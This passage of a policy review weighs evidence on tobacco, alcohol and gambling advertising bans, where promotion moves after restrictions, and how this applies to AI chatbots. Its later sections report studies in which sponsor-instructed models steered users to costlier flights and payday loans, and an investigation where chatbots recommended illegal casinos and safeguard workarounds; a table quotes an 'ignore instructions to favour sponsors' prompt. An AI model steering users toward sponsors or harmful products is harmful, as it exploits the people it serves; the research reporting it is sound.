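| Currently smoking | Odds ratio 0.80 | 0.68 to 0.95 |
| Starting to smoke | Hazard ratio 0.63 | 0.48 to 0.82 |
| Quitting | Odds ratio 1.10 | 0.86 to 1.40 |

The first result is a 20% reduction in the odds of smoking, although the press release from BMJ Group, the journal's publisher, at one point describes it as a 20% lower prevalence. If 25% of adults smoke, the odds are 25/75, or 0.333. Reducing them by 20% gives 0.267, which corresponds to a prevalence of 0.267/1.267, or about 21%. Prevalence therefore falls by about 4 percentage points, which means 16% fewer smokers. The confidence interval for the new prevalence runs from about 18.5% to 24%.

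A hazard ratio compares how quickly something happens in two groups. If 10 of every 100 young non-smokers would otherwise start smoking within a few years, a hazard ratio of 0.63 means about 6 would.

It makes sense for a ban to affect starting more than quitting, because advertising may encourage people to start smoking, but addiction makes it hard to stop. Adult smoking should therefore fall slowly. After ten years, people who reached smoking age under the ban would make up about a sixth of the population aged 15 to 75. If 37% fewer of them smoked, and smoking were otherwise equally common at every age, total smoking would fall by only about 6%, compared with the pooled estimate of 16%. Two things could partly explain the difference: studies of teenagers would show faster falls, and the result for quitting is uncertain, so bans may also help people quit. But other policies and the general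 decline in smoking probably account for some of the 16%.

Most of the studies were observational and had no direct comparison group, so their estimates of a ban's effect could easily include a decline that was already under way. Three had a high risk of bias, and nearly all the others had a moderate risk. The results also differed greatly. By the usual measure, 98.7% of the variation in the results on current smoking came from real differences between the studies rather than chance. The average of 0.80 is therefore a poor forecast of any particular ban's effect.

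Most of the 16 studies assessed only partial bans, which is hard to avoid because only 17 of the 182 parties to the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty have banned every type of tobacco promotion it lists. Saad and colleagues think comprehensive bans would probably do more, but their pooled results don't test this. If anything, the results suggest that partial bans have some effect.

*A systematic review and network meta-analysis of population-level interventions to tackle smoking* (Akter, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) covers far more research, with 476 studies of many kinds of policy. A network meta-analysis ranks policies that no study has compared directly, by using how each performed against a shared alternative. Three policies clearly reduced smoking prevalence: bans on smoking in certain places (odds ratio 0.81), anti-tobacco campaigns (0.85) and tax increases (0.88).

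Advertising bans are absent from the ranking, but this doesn't show that they failed, because the policies that Akter and colleagues list include no general category for them. The list does include bans on displaying cigarettes in shops, with 12 studies. The odds ratios of 0.80 in one review and 0.88 in the other also don't show that advertising bans work better than taxes, because the two reviews used different studies and methods. A government that could adopt only one policy would have firmer evidence for a tax.

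### Whether the lesson holds for alcohol

The argument about diminishing returns should apply to any product that companies advertise heavily, so alcohol is a useful test of it. However, the evidence on alcohol is much weaker. Cochrane's *Does banning or restricting advertising for alcohol result in less drinking of alcohol?* (2014) found only four studies that met its standards and rated all four very low quality. It found too little good evidence to recommend for or against a ban.

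One of the four was a randomised trial of 80 young Dutch men who watched a film with commercial breaks. Those who saw neutral commercials drank 0.73 fewer drinks than those who saw alcohol commercials. The trial lasted an hour and a half, so it provides evidence about the immediate effect of alcohol commercials on drinking but not about the effect of a national ban.

The other three studies followed alcohol sales in Canadian provinces in the 1970s and 1980s. In the two provinces that introduced a ban, beer consumption rose by 1.1% on average, with a confidence interval from a 5.3% fall to a 7.5% rise. A third province lifted a total ban but kept the ban on spirits advertising. Monthly beer sales then rose by about 15,000 litres and spirits sales fell by about 22,000 litres, with no clear change in the total. The advertising may have led people to drink beer instead of spirits, as the industry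 would expect, but evidence from one province isn't enough to be sure.

A later systematic review by Manthey and colleagues, published in 2024, didn't resolve the matter either. Six of its 11 studies found no effect.

Comparisons between countries are more favourable to bans. Saffer describes a study of 17 countries from 1970 to 1983. Alcohol consumption was about 16% lower where governments banned spirits advertising than where they had no ban, and another 11% lower where they also banned beer and wine advertising. These gaps may partly reflect long-standing differences in how much people in those countries drink.

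Saffer and Dhaval Dave later studied data from 20 countries over 26 years, allowing for the possibility that drinking affects the law. They found that one additional ban could reduce consumption by 5% to 8%. They also found that governments were more likely to ban alcohol advertising when people drank more. If heavier drinking leads to bans, a simple comparison makes bans look less effective than they are. Nelson had argued that tobacco bans, by contrast, followed a fall in smoking.

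### Lithuania's full ban

On 1 January 2018 Lithuania banned almost all alcohol marketing, including on social media. *Full alcohol marketing ban and adolescent drinking patterns* (Correia, Manthey and colleagues, 2026) used school surveys to test whether teenagers got drunk less often after the ban. The surveys covered 84,189 pupils aged 15 and 16 in Lithuania, Estonia, Latvia, Poland, France and Italy, in 2007, 2011, 2015 and 2019.

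The researchers used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a place that adopted a rule with the change in places that didn't. For example, if drunkenness fell by half in Lithuania and by a quarter elsewhere, Lithuania's level would be 0.50/0.75, or two thirds, of that expected without the ban. The method assumes that without the ban, drunkenness in Lithuania would have changed as it did in the other countries, apart from differences the researchers adjust for.

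The main result was 35% fewer occasions of drunkenness under a full ban than under Italy's marketing controls, the weakest in the sample (confidence interval 23% to 44%). For Lithuania, the model predicted 0.94 occasions per pupil in 2019 with the ban and 1.31 without it, a reduction of 28%. It also predicted that 27.8% of Lithuanian pupils had been drunk in the past year with the ban, compared with 32.9% without it.

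Comparing 1.31 with 0.94 is fairer than using the larger gap in the abstract, because both numbers come from the model. The abstract compares the model's prediction of 1.28 occasions without the ban to the average of 0.73 that pupils reported with it.

The effect of Lithuania's marketing ban is hard to isolate because the country changed other alcohol policies at around the same time. On the day the ban began, it also raised the drinking age from 18 to 20 and shortened the hours in which shops could sell alcohol. On Sundays, for instance, sales had to stop at 3pm instead of 10pm. The previous year, it had raised taxes on beer and wine by 111% and on spirits by 28%, according to *The Comprehensive Alcohol Advertising Ban in Lithuania* (2022).

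Christopher Snowdon works for the Institute of Economic Affairs, a British free-market think tank that opposes many restrictions of this kind. In *Last Orders for Evidence* (2026), he argues that nobody can separate the effects of these policies using one survey from 2015 and another from 2019, and that drunkenness in Lithuania may have fallen before the ban began. He also points out that it had been falling since 2007.

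In response to the point about earlier trends, Correia and colleagues say the steep fall in drunkenness between 2007 and 2011 coincided with strong alcohol controls that Lithuania introduced in 2008 and 2009. Between 2011 and 2015, when Lithuania made no major changes, drunkenness there fell much as it did elsewhere in Europe. This supports the comparison, though it is only one interval.

Their answer to the problem of simultaneous policies is less convincing. They scored each country on the strictness of its taxes, age limits, sales hours and other rules, and included each score in the model if it helped explain drunkenness. The main model included the scores for taxes and age limits but not sales hours. It did adjust for how easily pupils thought they could get alcohol, which may capture part of the effect of shorter hours.

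Unexpectedly, the model associated the strictest age limits with 64% more drunkenness than the loosest. Correia and colleagues suggest that countries such as France and Italy may have raised their age limits because teenagers were drinking more. But Lithuania raised its age limit alongside its marketing ban. The model therefore predicted that drunkenness there would rise, and its estimate of the marketing ban's effect includes preventing that rise as well as the fall that occurred.

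Removing the age-limit score shrank the estimated effect of a full ban from 35% to 21%. The lower figure is more believable, but the model then didn't account for the higher drinking age. The higher age could have affected 15-year-olds, since their 18-year-old friends could no longer buy alcohol for them, so the 21% may include some of the benefit of the age limit. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't test whether the policies strengthened one another.

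The narrow confidence interval is also misleading. With more than 84,000 pupils, the survey measures average drunkenness precisely, but the data include a full ban in only one country and one survey year. Anything else that happened to Lithuanian teenagers between 2015 and 2019 could look like an effect of the ban, and surveying more of them would not solve this problem.

Some of Snowdon's criticisms are mistaken. He objects to adjusting for the general trend, but the adjustment is needed to avoid crediting Lithuania's ban with a decline that also happened in countries without one. He says it is unclear what the survey found, but the study reports that average drunkenness in Lithuania fell from 2.31 occasions in 2007 to 0.73 in 2019, from the highest of the six countries to the lowest. *Assessing the impact of Lithuania's 2018 alcohol marketing ban on adolescent alcohol use* (2025) had also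 set out the study's plan a year earlier, which limited the researchers' freedom to choose a method that gave the answer they wanted.

Lithuania's whole package of measures probably reduced teenage drunkenness, and the marketing ban may well have contributed. The study is weaker evidence that a full ban works better than a partial one. Its main model puts marketing control on a scale and gives every step the same effect, so it can't show whether moving to a full ban has a larger effect than earlier steps. A second version compared a full ban with all weaker restrictions and found a 44% reduction, but that result, too, depends entirely on Lithuania in 2019.

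### Gambling bans are too recent or too tangled

Several European countries have heavily restricted gambling advertising in recent years. Italy passed a ban on almost all gambling advertising and sponsorship in 2018. Belgium banned most gambling advertising in 2023 but gave professional sports clubs until 2028 to give up their gambling sponsors. Spain and the Netherlands allowed more. Spain confined most broadcast advertisements to between 1am and 5am, while the Netherlands banned untargeted advertising but still allows some targeted advertising online.

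Few evaluations seem to isolate the effect of these bans, and doing so well would be difficult. Italy let existing advertising contracts run until July 2019, and the pandemic stopped most sport and closed betting shops about eight months later. The Netherlands opened its market to licensed online gambling firms in October 2021, less than two years before it restricted their advertising, so betting there was already changing quickly. Belgium's ban isn't yet complete. A rise or fall in betting after any of these laws is therefore weak evidence about the effect of advertising.

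The best evidence on gambling is the World Cup comparison and the Australian opt-out trial described earlier. They suggest that promotion leads to extra bets, but neither measured the effect of a national ban covering nearly every advertising channel. A government that bans gambling advertising today is relying mainly on those small studies and on the experience with tobacco.

### Full coverage without a list of media

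Lawmakers can ban nearly all tobacco advertising because they can list the places where companies advertise. A similar list for AI content would be incomplete, because even if a regulator named chatbots, generated posts and recommendation feeds, a developer could soon put the same model into a voice assistant or a game.

Even Lithuania's ban on alcohol advertising left a good deal of alcohol content online. *The Comprehensive Alcohol Advertising Ban in Lithuania* reports that researchers monitoring social media found illegal alcohol advertising in only 1.4% of posts. But 5.9% of Instagram posts and 8.3% of Facebook posts were related to alcohol, so roughly four in five alcohol-related posts were not illegal advertisements. Influencers produced nearly half of the alcohol-related posts on Instagram. Much of what an engagement-trained model writes about drinking would probably not count as illegal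 advertising either, because no brewer pays for it, so a full ban on alcohol advertising could leave it untouched.

The argument about closing media applies to AI in one respect. A tobacco company barred from television advertising moves its money to magazines, and a model prevented from pleasing users in one way can learn another, as the booking chatbot did in the study by Williams and colleagues. A rule against particular phrases or formats is therefore like a ban on television advertising alone. It may be even easier to get around, because a company has to pay for magazine space, while normal training finds new wording anyway.

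The other half of the argument, saturation, may not apply to chatbots. Partial tobacco bans do little if smokers see so many advertisements that losing some hardly matters. A chatbot may encourage a bet only rarely, but just when the user is deciding whether to place one. If each of these replies has a separate effect, halving the number of replies would roughly halve the harm, and a partial restriction would be well worth having. On the other hand, extra arguments made no clear difference in the eight-week experiment on covert political persuasion. No one seems to have measured how repeated encouragement from a chatbot affects drinking or betting.

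For AI, a full ban would have to depend on what the output encourages. It could cover any output, paid for or not, that encourages smoking, heavy drinking or risky betting, in every product that uses the model. It shouldn't cover every mention of those subjects. People lose little when cigarette advertisements disappear, but a chatbot that refused to discuss alcohol couldn't help someone who wants to drink less.

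Coverage also depends on which companies have to follow the rule. A strict rule that binds only the largest developers is still a partial restriction on the market, because a user who wants encouragement to bet can open a chatbot the rule doesn't cover in a few seconds.

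## Predicting where the promotion will move

Companies barred from one kind of promotion can pay for another, and their customers can switch to another product. Economists call this substitution. A regulator can't predict it exactly, but the tobacco, alcohol and gambling industries have moved their promotion in a few recognisable ways, and American cigarette companies have had to report their promotional spending for decades.

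### The 1971 ban on cigarette commercials

In the 1960s the Fairness Doctrine required American broadcasters to cover controversial issues in a balanced way. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting, decided that the rule applied to cigarette commercials. Stations that carried them therefore had to donate air time to anti-smoking messages, according to the CDC's *Selected Actions of the U.S. Government Regarding the Regulation of Tobacco Sales*.

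The antismoking messages began in July 1967. In *The Effects of Government Regulation on Teenage Smoking*, Lewit, Coate and Grossman (1981) report that the three main networks broadcast 1,300 of them in 1968 and 1,560 in 1970. The air time for the 1970 messages was worth $75 million, about a third of the value of the cigarette commercials.

Congress banned cigarette commercials on television and radio, starting in January 1971. Stations no longer had cigarette commercials to balance with anti-smoking messages, so most of those messages disappeared too.

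The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which regulates American advertising, still publishes what the companies spent at that time. These figures, in millions of dollars, come from the FTC's *Cigarette Report for 2022* (2023).

| Medium | 1970 | 1971 | 1974 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television and radio | 217.4 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Newspapers | 14.7 | 59.3 | 80.5 |
| Magazines | 49.5 | 98.3 | 114.6 |
| Billboards, posters and other outdoor | 11.7 | 60.6 | 71.4 |
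| Direct advertising and other | 21.4 | 31.2 | 40.3 |
| Total | 314.7 | 251.6 | 306.8 |

Broadcast spending fell by $215 million in 1971, and spending on everything else rose by $152 million. So about 71 cents of every dollar that left broadcasting went to another medium within a year. Billboard spending grew fivefold.

By 1974 the total was almost back to its 1970 level, but consumer prices had risen by about 27%, so in real terms it was still about 23% lower. The table leaves out promotions that the companies didn't count as advertising. In the FTC's broader figures, spending rose from $361 million in 1970 to $639 million in 1976, well ahead of inflation.

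The effect on smoking is less clear. Manufacturers sold 540 billion cigarettes in 1968, 534 billion in 1970 and 585 billion in 1973. Consumption per adult fell in every year that the anti-smoking messages ran, and its long decline resumed only after 1973. The political scientist Gideon Doron considered the ban a neat example of an industry using regulation for its own purposes.

*Changes in the Smoking-and-Health Environment*, a chapter of the US Surgeon General's 1989 report on smoking, describes several attempts to measure the effect. In 1972 the economist James Hamilton estimated that cigarette advertising raised consumption by 95 cigarettes per person a year, while the anti-smoking messages lowered it by 531. By those estimates, ending both would raise consumption by a net 436 cigarettes per person a year, roughly a tenth of what the average adult smoked.

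Nothing that large seems to have happened. Sales rose by 9% between 1970 and 1973, and growth in the adult population probably explains more than half of that. This suggests that 436 is too high, but it doesn't refute Hamilton, because some anti-smoking messages continued and smokers change their habits slowly.

Other estimates of the messages' effect range from nothing to 14% of consumption. One group of economists argued that the ban increased smoking in another way, by saving the companies money, which let them cut prices. But advertising spending soon recovered, and higher taxes raised the real price of cigarettes in the first two years of the ban.

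Lewit and colleagues used a national survey of 12- to 17-year-olds that ran from 1966 to 1970. Of those interviewed before the anti-smoking messages began, 14.6% smoked, compared with 12.4% of those interviewed afterwards. Supporters of the advertising ban had argued that the messages didn't work on teenagers, because a different survey showed teenage smoking rising from 11.5% in 1968 to 15.2% in 1970. Lewit and colleagues replied that this survey had no "before" figure, because the messages were already on air in 1968. Their own survey covered too few years to separate the messages' effect from other trends. They concluded that the ban was neither better nor worse than the policy it replaced.

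The evidence that advertising money moved is much stronger than the evidence that smoking rose. The loss of the anti-smoking messages is still a useful warning that a rule removing promotion can also remove any protection that depends on it. For example, banning betting advertisements that carry a helpline number would also remove that number.

### From advertisements to discounts

Cigarette companies moved their money again after the 1998 Master Settlement Agreement banned most outdoor advertising. Outdoor spending fell from $295 million in 1998 to $54 million in 1999, while magazine spending rose from $281 million to $377 million. Total marketing spending rose from $6.7 billion to $8.2 billion. Most of the extra money went on payments to retailers and wholesalers and on offers such as "buy one, get one free".

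By 2022 tobacco companies had almost stopped using conventional advertising. They spent $8.01 billion on marketing that year, 85.9% of it on price discounts, payments to retailers and wholesalers to lower the price smokers pay. They spent about $8 million, or 0.1%, on magazine and outdoor advertising combined.

The discounts average about 79 cents per pack of 20. Lewit and colleagues estimated that a 10% price cut would raise the share of teenagers who smoke by about 12%, and they cite a best estimate for adults that implies a much weaker response. If a pack sells for $8 after a 79-cent discount, the discount has lowered the price by 9%, which by their estimate would mean about 11% more teenage smokers. That estimate uses data from the 1960s, and retailers may not pass on the whole discount, so the true figure could be quite different. But a discount can clearly recruit young smokers without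 any advertising imagery.

Advertising rules were one reason for the change. Taxes and the cost of the settlement were another, because they pushed prices up and gave companies more reason to offer discounts. The figures don't show that the restrictions failed, since cigarette sales fell from 459 billion in 1998 to 174 billion in 2022.

Customers can also move to other products. According to the FTC, smokeless tobacco manufacturers sold $1.06 billion of tobacco-free nicotine pouches, lozenges and similar products in 2022, more than double the $453 million of 2020. Smokers who switched to pouches probably improved their health, while non-smokers who took them up didn't, and the sales figures don't show how many buyers were in each group.

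### Beer brands without the alcohol

Where ads for a restricted product are banned, a company can also keep promoting the brand by advertising a permitted product that shares its name or look. This is called surrogate marketing, and low-alcohol and alcohol-free drinks are well suited to it.

Ireland has banned alcohol advertising on the playing area during sports events since November 2021. At rugby internationals in Dublin a few months later, the pitch carried the logo of Guinness 0.0, an alcohol-free stout with the same name and colours as ordinary Guinness. Some brands promote themselves without any permitted product. At the 2016 European football championship in France, where the Loi Évin bans alcohol sponsorship, Carlsberg's pitch-side boards displayed the word "Probably", taken from its best-known slogan, in the brand's usual lettering.

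Alcohol-free beer helps some people drink less, so banning its advertising would have a downside. It's also hard to measure how much ordinary beer this advertising sells, because brewers usually advertise the ordinary version at the same time.

A regulator can still compare a product's share of advertising with its share of sales. Suppose alcohol-free beer makes up 3% of a brewer's sales and 30% of its advertising. The brewer may be building a new market. But if most of the alcohol-free advertising appears where beer advertising is illegal, the brewer is more likely to be promoting its main brand.

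Britain has tried a middle course since 2024, with separate rules in its advertising codes for drinks of 0.5% alcohol or less that companies sell as alternatives to alcoholic ones. Advertisers can't aim these drinks at under-18s, and an advertisement that also promotes a full-strength drink has to follow the alcohol rules.

### Betting commercials around the match

In August 2019, British bookmakers voluntarily stopped showing television commercials during live sport that starts before 9pm. This "whistle-to-whistle" ban runs from five minutes before the event to five minutes after it. Horse and greyhound racing are exempt.

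The Betting and Gaming Council, the bookmakers' trade body, says children saw 97% fewer betting commercials because of the ban. The figure comes from a study the council commissioned from the research firm Enders Analysis, and covers only the minutes when the ban applied. Over whole sports programmes, including the build-up and the discussion afterwards, the study found a fall of 70%.

A fall of 70% is still large, but we can't tell from it whether bookmakers moved commercials to the build-up. To work that out, we need to know what share of the children's exposure came from inside the window beforehand. If the share was 72%, exposure outside the window stayed the same, but if it was 80%, exposure outside must have risen by about 38%.

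Neither figure includes radio, social media, or logos on shirts and pitch-side boards. Researchers at the University of Bristol counted gambling messages in all of these, and in television news, over the opening weekend of the 2023–24 Premier League season. They found 10,999, more than half of them in live match broadcasts. A year later they found 29,145.

These counts are compatible with the 97% because they measure something different. Enders counted how many times children saw a commercial, whereas the Bristol team counted every appearance of a message, however brief and whoever was watching. A logo on a board for two seconds is probably less persuasive than a 30-second commercial offering a free bet. The team also had no matching count from before August 2019, when gambling logos were already common in football. So the Bristol counts show how much promotion the ban didn't cover, but not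 how much of it moved there because of the ban.

The World Cup study by McGrane and colleagues is better evidence that the ban left a gap. Every group-stage match in 2022 kicked off before 9pm British time, so any betting commercials on ITV should have run outside the whistle-to-whistle window. Frequent bettors still bet more often around ITV's matches than around the BBC's. Both channels showed the same pitch-side boards, so logos can't easily explain the difference. A ban that starts five minutes before kick-off probably still lets bookmakers advertise during some of their most useful minutes, when people are deciding what to bet on.

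### What OpenAI's advertising policy covers

AI companies have begun to write similar rules for themselves. OpenAI's advertising policy of 20 November 2026 bans paid advertisements for alcoholic drinks, cigarettes, vaping and other nicotine products, casinos, sports betting, lotteries and poker for cash prizes. Reviewers, mostly automated, check the advertiser, the advertisement and the page it links to. For example, a food delivery company can't use an advertisement that leads to alcohol delivery.

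OpenAI's policy also keeps all advertising out of certain conversations, and it is stricter about gambling than about alcohol or tobacco. It bars advertisements from any discussion of gambling, but its rule on drinking and smoking covers only conversations in which the user asks for instructions or promotion. Other conversations about drinking or smoking may still be protected, since OpenAI also excludes advertisements from conversations about sensitive health conditions and emotional vulnerability.

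Some exceptions in OpenAI's advertising rules could allow surrogate marketing. The ban on alcoholic drinks applies above 0.5% alcohol, so an alcohol-free beer with a famous name may be acceptable, although OpenAI could still reject it as promoting alcohol. Casinos can advertise hotel stays and shows if gambling isn't the focus, but guests who book a room will still be exposed to gambling when they arrive.

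Other parts of the policy have loosened since ChatGPT first carried advertisements. On 9 February 2026, OpenAI announced the launch of a test in the United States, with no advertisements near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". In March it said it would expand the test to Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and in May it added Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea.

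By November, approved American advertisers could promote health insurance, dietary supplements, dental services and medical tests. Approved financial firms could promote credit cards, personal loans and investing services, and licensed lawyers could advertise. The health exclusion had narrowed to serious distress and sensitive conditions affecting the user or someone close to them. The restrictions had fairly clearly loosened, although the two documents aren't perfectly comparable, because the February announcement described where advertisements could appear and didn't list every permitted product.

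OpenAI hasn't relaxed its refusal of alcohol, tobacco and gambling advertising in the same way. But its policy lists these products as "currently disallowed" and illicit drugs as "never eligible". A regulator shouldn't treat a company's present policy as permanent, especially when the company earns money from each new category it allows.

The larger limitation is that this advertising policy covers only what companies pay OpenAI to display, not what ChatGPT recommends in its own answers. OpenAI says that advertisements don't influence those answers. If so, a bookmaker can't buy a favourable answer, but ChatGPT could still recommend a bookmaker without being paid to.

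### When the chatbot has a sponsor

Other companies may build chatbots that do mix sponsorship with advice. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*. They told each model that it was a booking assistant and suggested that it favour certain sponsoring airlines. When a user asked for a flight, the model had to choose between a cheap one and a sponsored one that cost about twice as much.

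Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. Models recommended the expensive flight more often to users who seemed well off (64.1% on average) than to users who seemed poor (48.6%). This gives poorer users some protection, but it also shows that a model can adapt its selling to the customer without being told to.

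Wu and colleagues also tested a harmful product, a predatory loan, that was relevant to the user's question. GPT-5.1 recommended the loan 71% of the time.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, May 2026) repeated much of this work with ten downloadable models and two older OpenAI models. The downloadable models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials and the OpenAI models in 53.0%. The team then tested four versions of a short request added to the user's message. The table gives the share of trials in which the model still recommended the sponsored flight.

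| What the user added | Ten downloadable models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest acceptable flight | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| Make a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable flight | 1.0% | 0% |

The last request worked best, but it combined asking for a table with an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. That instruction alone nearly eliminated sponsored choices. The experiment doesn't show what a table would do for a user who hadn't said how to choose.

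The percentages also depend on which model classifies the replies. Maier and colleagues used three models to classify the same replies, and the sponsored share for the downloadable models was 47%, 65% or 71%. The fall after the request for a table was similar with all three classifiers, so that result is more reliable than the starting level.

Maier and colleagues make an exception for harmful products. In another test, they told the models to promote three payday lenders, whose short-term loans are usually very expensive, and had a user describe money troubles. The downloadable models promoted a lender in 958 of 1,000 trials, and the OpenAI models did so in all 200.

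Those counts are probably somewhat too high. The team searched each reply for the lenders' names and for phrases such as "payday loan", so a warning against payday loans would count as promotion. They read 30 replies and estimated the overcount at below 2%, but that sample is too small to support the estimate, because even if none of the 30 was wrong, the true error rate could be as high as 10%. Correcting for an error of that size would still leave a very high rate of promotion.

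Maier and colleagues didn't test whether asking for a table helps with payday loans. They argue that it wouldn't, because a person in financial distress is in no position to shop around. The argument is even stronger for gambling, because comparing five bookmakers doesn't help a problem gambler the way comparing fares helps someone find the cheapest flight. They conclude that safety training is the only control left for such products.

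Both studies put the sponsor's wishes into the model's instructions, so they show what an operator could get a model to do rather than what ChatGPT does with its labelled advertisements. In Maier's lending test, the model was also following a direct request to promote. But a betting company that builds its own assistant on one of these models could write much the same instructions.

### Free recommendations for illegal casinos

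Some chatbots have promoted gambling without a sponsor. In March 2026 the Guardian and Investigate Europe, a group of journalists, published a test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI using six prompts about casinos without a British licence. All five could be pushed to recommend illegal casinos, and some of the advice covered ways around gambling safeguards, according to eWeek's *AI Chatbots Point Users to Illegal Gambling Sites, Investigation Finds* (2026).

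Investigate Europe's *AI chatbots lure vulnerable gamblers to unlicensed betting websites* describes some ordinary prompts, such as a request for online casinos with the best bonuses and fast payouts. In Greece, ChatGPT praised the "remarkable features" of ten casinos, all on the Greek regulator's blacklist. In Austria, Copilot recommended unlicensed casinos.

Six prompts can show that a failure is possible, but not how often real users encounter it. The investigation also doesn't show that an engagement reward caused the failure. Paulo Dimas, who heads a Portuguese research organisation, told the journalists that illegal operators flood the internet with promotional pages and that models learn from them. If Dimas is right, changing the reward wouldn't remove the problem, and developers would need to filter their data or check casinos against official lists.

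A blacklisted casino can get a warm recommendation in ChatGPT for free, even though a licensed casino can't buy a betting advertisement there.

### Likely escape routes for AI promotion

No government seems to have measured how promotion moves after a restriction on AI content, so the routes below are inferences from these cases.

The most likely move is from paid to unpaid recommendation. A bookmaker that can't buy a place beside an answer can pay for web pages that models will read, and so try to get into the answer itself. Whether a ban on paid advertisements still helps depends on two numbers. Let *s* be the share of promotion that moves, and *k* its effect in the new place compared with the old. The ban then removes this fraction of the original effect:

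1 − *s* × *k*

About 71% of the money spent on broadcast cigarette advertising moved to print in 1971. If it had worked just as well there, the ban would have removed 29% of the advertising's effect. With AI, promotion might move from labelled advertisements to a chatbot's own suggestions, which people may trust more. If 71% of the promotion moved and became 1.5 times as effective (an invented figure), the total effect would be about 7% greater than before the ban. A rule that covers paid placements should therefore also cover unpaid recommendations of the same products.

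Advertisements could also reach the model through its tools. AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user, often use outside services to search or book things. *Ads for Agents* (2026) studies services of this kind that supply ads. A sponsor's message could then arrive as a search result, outside the chatbot company's own advertising system.

Companies may also replace one engagement measure with another. Suppose a rule bars training on time spent, and a developer rewards thumbs-up instead. Let ρ be the correlation between the two measures across possible replies. If the relationship is roughly linear, selecting replies for thumbs-up raises time spent by ρ times as much as selecting equally hard for time spent itself. With a correlation of 0.7, the developer keeps 70% of the effect the rule was meant to remove. The correlation won't always be high. In Meta's experiment, a chatbot trained on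 heart reactions learned to say goodbye, which is unlikely to prolong conversations. But a developer can try several permitted measures and keep the one that best preserves engagement. It can also stop training on engagement and release whichever version brings users back most often.

Promotion could also move from the services a rule covers to models that anyone can download. The ten downloadable models in Maier's study come with no advertising department that could turn down a casino, and whoever runs one writes its instructions. Retraining one to win an audience also takes little computing, as El and Zou's short training runs showed. The company that released the model can't withdraw a copy that someone else is running.

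Most ordinary users probably won't install a model themselves to get betting tips. The bigger risk is that a betting site or a companion app installs one and offers it to them. A rule that applies to whoever runs the chatbot, as well as whoever trained the model, would cover those services if the regulator can reach their operators, but it usually can't reach unlicensed casinos.

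## Choosing between warning users and changing the training reward

Rules on paid advertising don't cover what a chatbot recommends on its own. A regulator can instead have companies either warn users, for example with a label or a reminder to take a break, or change the training reward so that harmful replies score lower. Governments have used warnings on cigarettes and gambling for decades, so there is plenty of evidence about them, some of it discouraging.

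### Safer gambling videos that raised interest in betting

Many British gambling companies have to spend 20% of their broadcast and digital advertising budgets on "safer gambling" messages. *Testing Safer Gambling Video Advertising* (Campbell, Mawby and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of whether such messages help, commissioned by the charity GambleAware. The researchers randomly assigned 4,013 adults in Great Britain to watch one of five safer gambling videos, or a video about gardening, on an imitation video-sharing site. Straight afterwards, a pop-up offered a free bet in an imitation gambling app. People who closed the pop-up watched another short video, then saw the offer again.

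| Video | Made by | Clicked the first pop-up | Clicked either pop-up | Agreed the video "makes me want to gamble" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gardening | (unrelated) | 6% | 10% | 13% |
| Magnets | GambleAware | 3% | 6% | 11% |
| Play at your best | Betfair | 4% | 6% | 23% |
| Take time to think | Betting and Gaming Council | 6% | 9% | 19% |
| Made to play safely | 888 | 15% | 16% | 25% |
| Top tips for positive play | William Hill | 18% | 19% | 21% |

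William Hill's video tripled the share of people who clicked the first pop-up, and 888's more than doubled it. Both effects are far too large to be chance. The extra clicks don't seem to have come from interest in the app's spending limits and other safety tools. Of the 443 people who entered the app, 393 took the free bet and 6 opened the safety tools.

According to GambleAware's summary of the trial, many of the industry's videos increase intentions to gamble. All four industry videos scored higher than the gardening video in the survey, but this is a rough measure, since 13% of people agreed that the gardening video made them want to gamble. The clicks are better evidence, and they rose for only two of the four.

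The evidence that GambleAware's own video reduced clicks is weaker. Clicks fell from 39 to 21, which is statistically significant on its own but not after correcting for testing five videos at once. Over both pop-ups, 41 people entered the app in both the GambleAware and Betfair groups, compared with 67 in the gardening group. The trial therefore shows that a bookmaker can make a "safer gambling" video that works as an advertisement, but not that charities make better warnings than bookmakers.

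Campbell and colleagues suspect that the videos backfired because they presented gambling as harmless fun. Among viewers, 45% thought 888's video suggested this and 38% thought William Hill's did, compared with 15% for GambleAware's, in which people describe how gambling harmed them. But 39% thought the same of Betfair's video, which didn't backfire. The videos also differed in music, branding and number of tips, so we can't tell from the trial which feature made some of them backfire.

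### What makes a warning work

The review *Designing Improved Safer Gambling Messages for Race and Sports Betting* reports that many studies have found that gamblers largely ignore general slogans, particularly on signs in gambling venues. Philip Newall and colleagues tested the British slogan "when the fun stops, stop" in a randomised online experiment in 2022 and found no sign that it reduced betting. An earlier trial of "take time to think" also found no effect, and this matches the result in the table.

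Specific information seems to do a little better. In *GPRU Safer Gambling Messaging Trial* (Bokobza, Faluvegi and colleagues, 2025), 4,532 people who gamble chose a game on an imitation gambling site and staked pretend money on it. Some saw no safer gambling message, and others saw one adapted from a real gambling company's website, which explained what help was available. The rest saw one of two messages written by the researchers, which used a rollercoaster comparison to present safety tools as something for everyone.

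The researchers' messages raised people's average stated likelihood of taking a protective step, such as setting a spending limit, from 21.1% to about 24.5%, but didn't clearly do better than the company's message. About 8% of people who saw no message left the site without choosing a game, compared with 14% to 17% of those who saw any of the three messages. But these people had come to do a survey, not to gamble, so leaving was easy. Among those who did choose a game, the messages made no clear difference to how much they bet.

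The gain in protective intentions came from people with no sign of a gambling problem, who needed it least. Their average likelihood rose from 13.4% to 20.6% with one of the researchers' messages and to 18.5% with the other. No message had a clear effect on people at some risk, who started at 32.7%.

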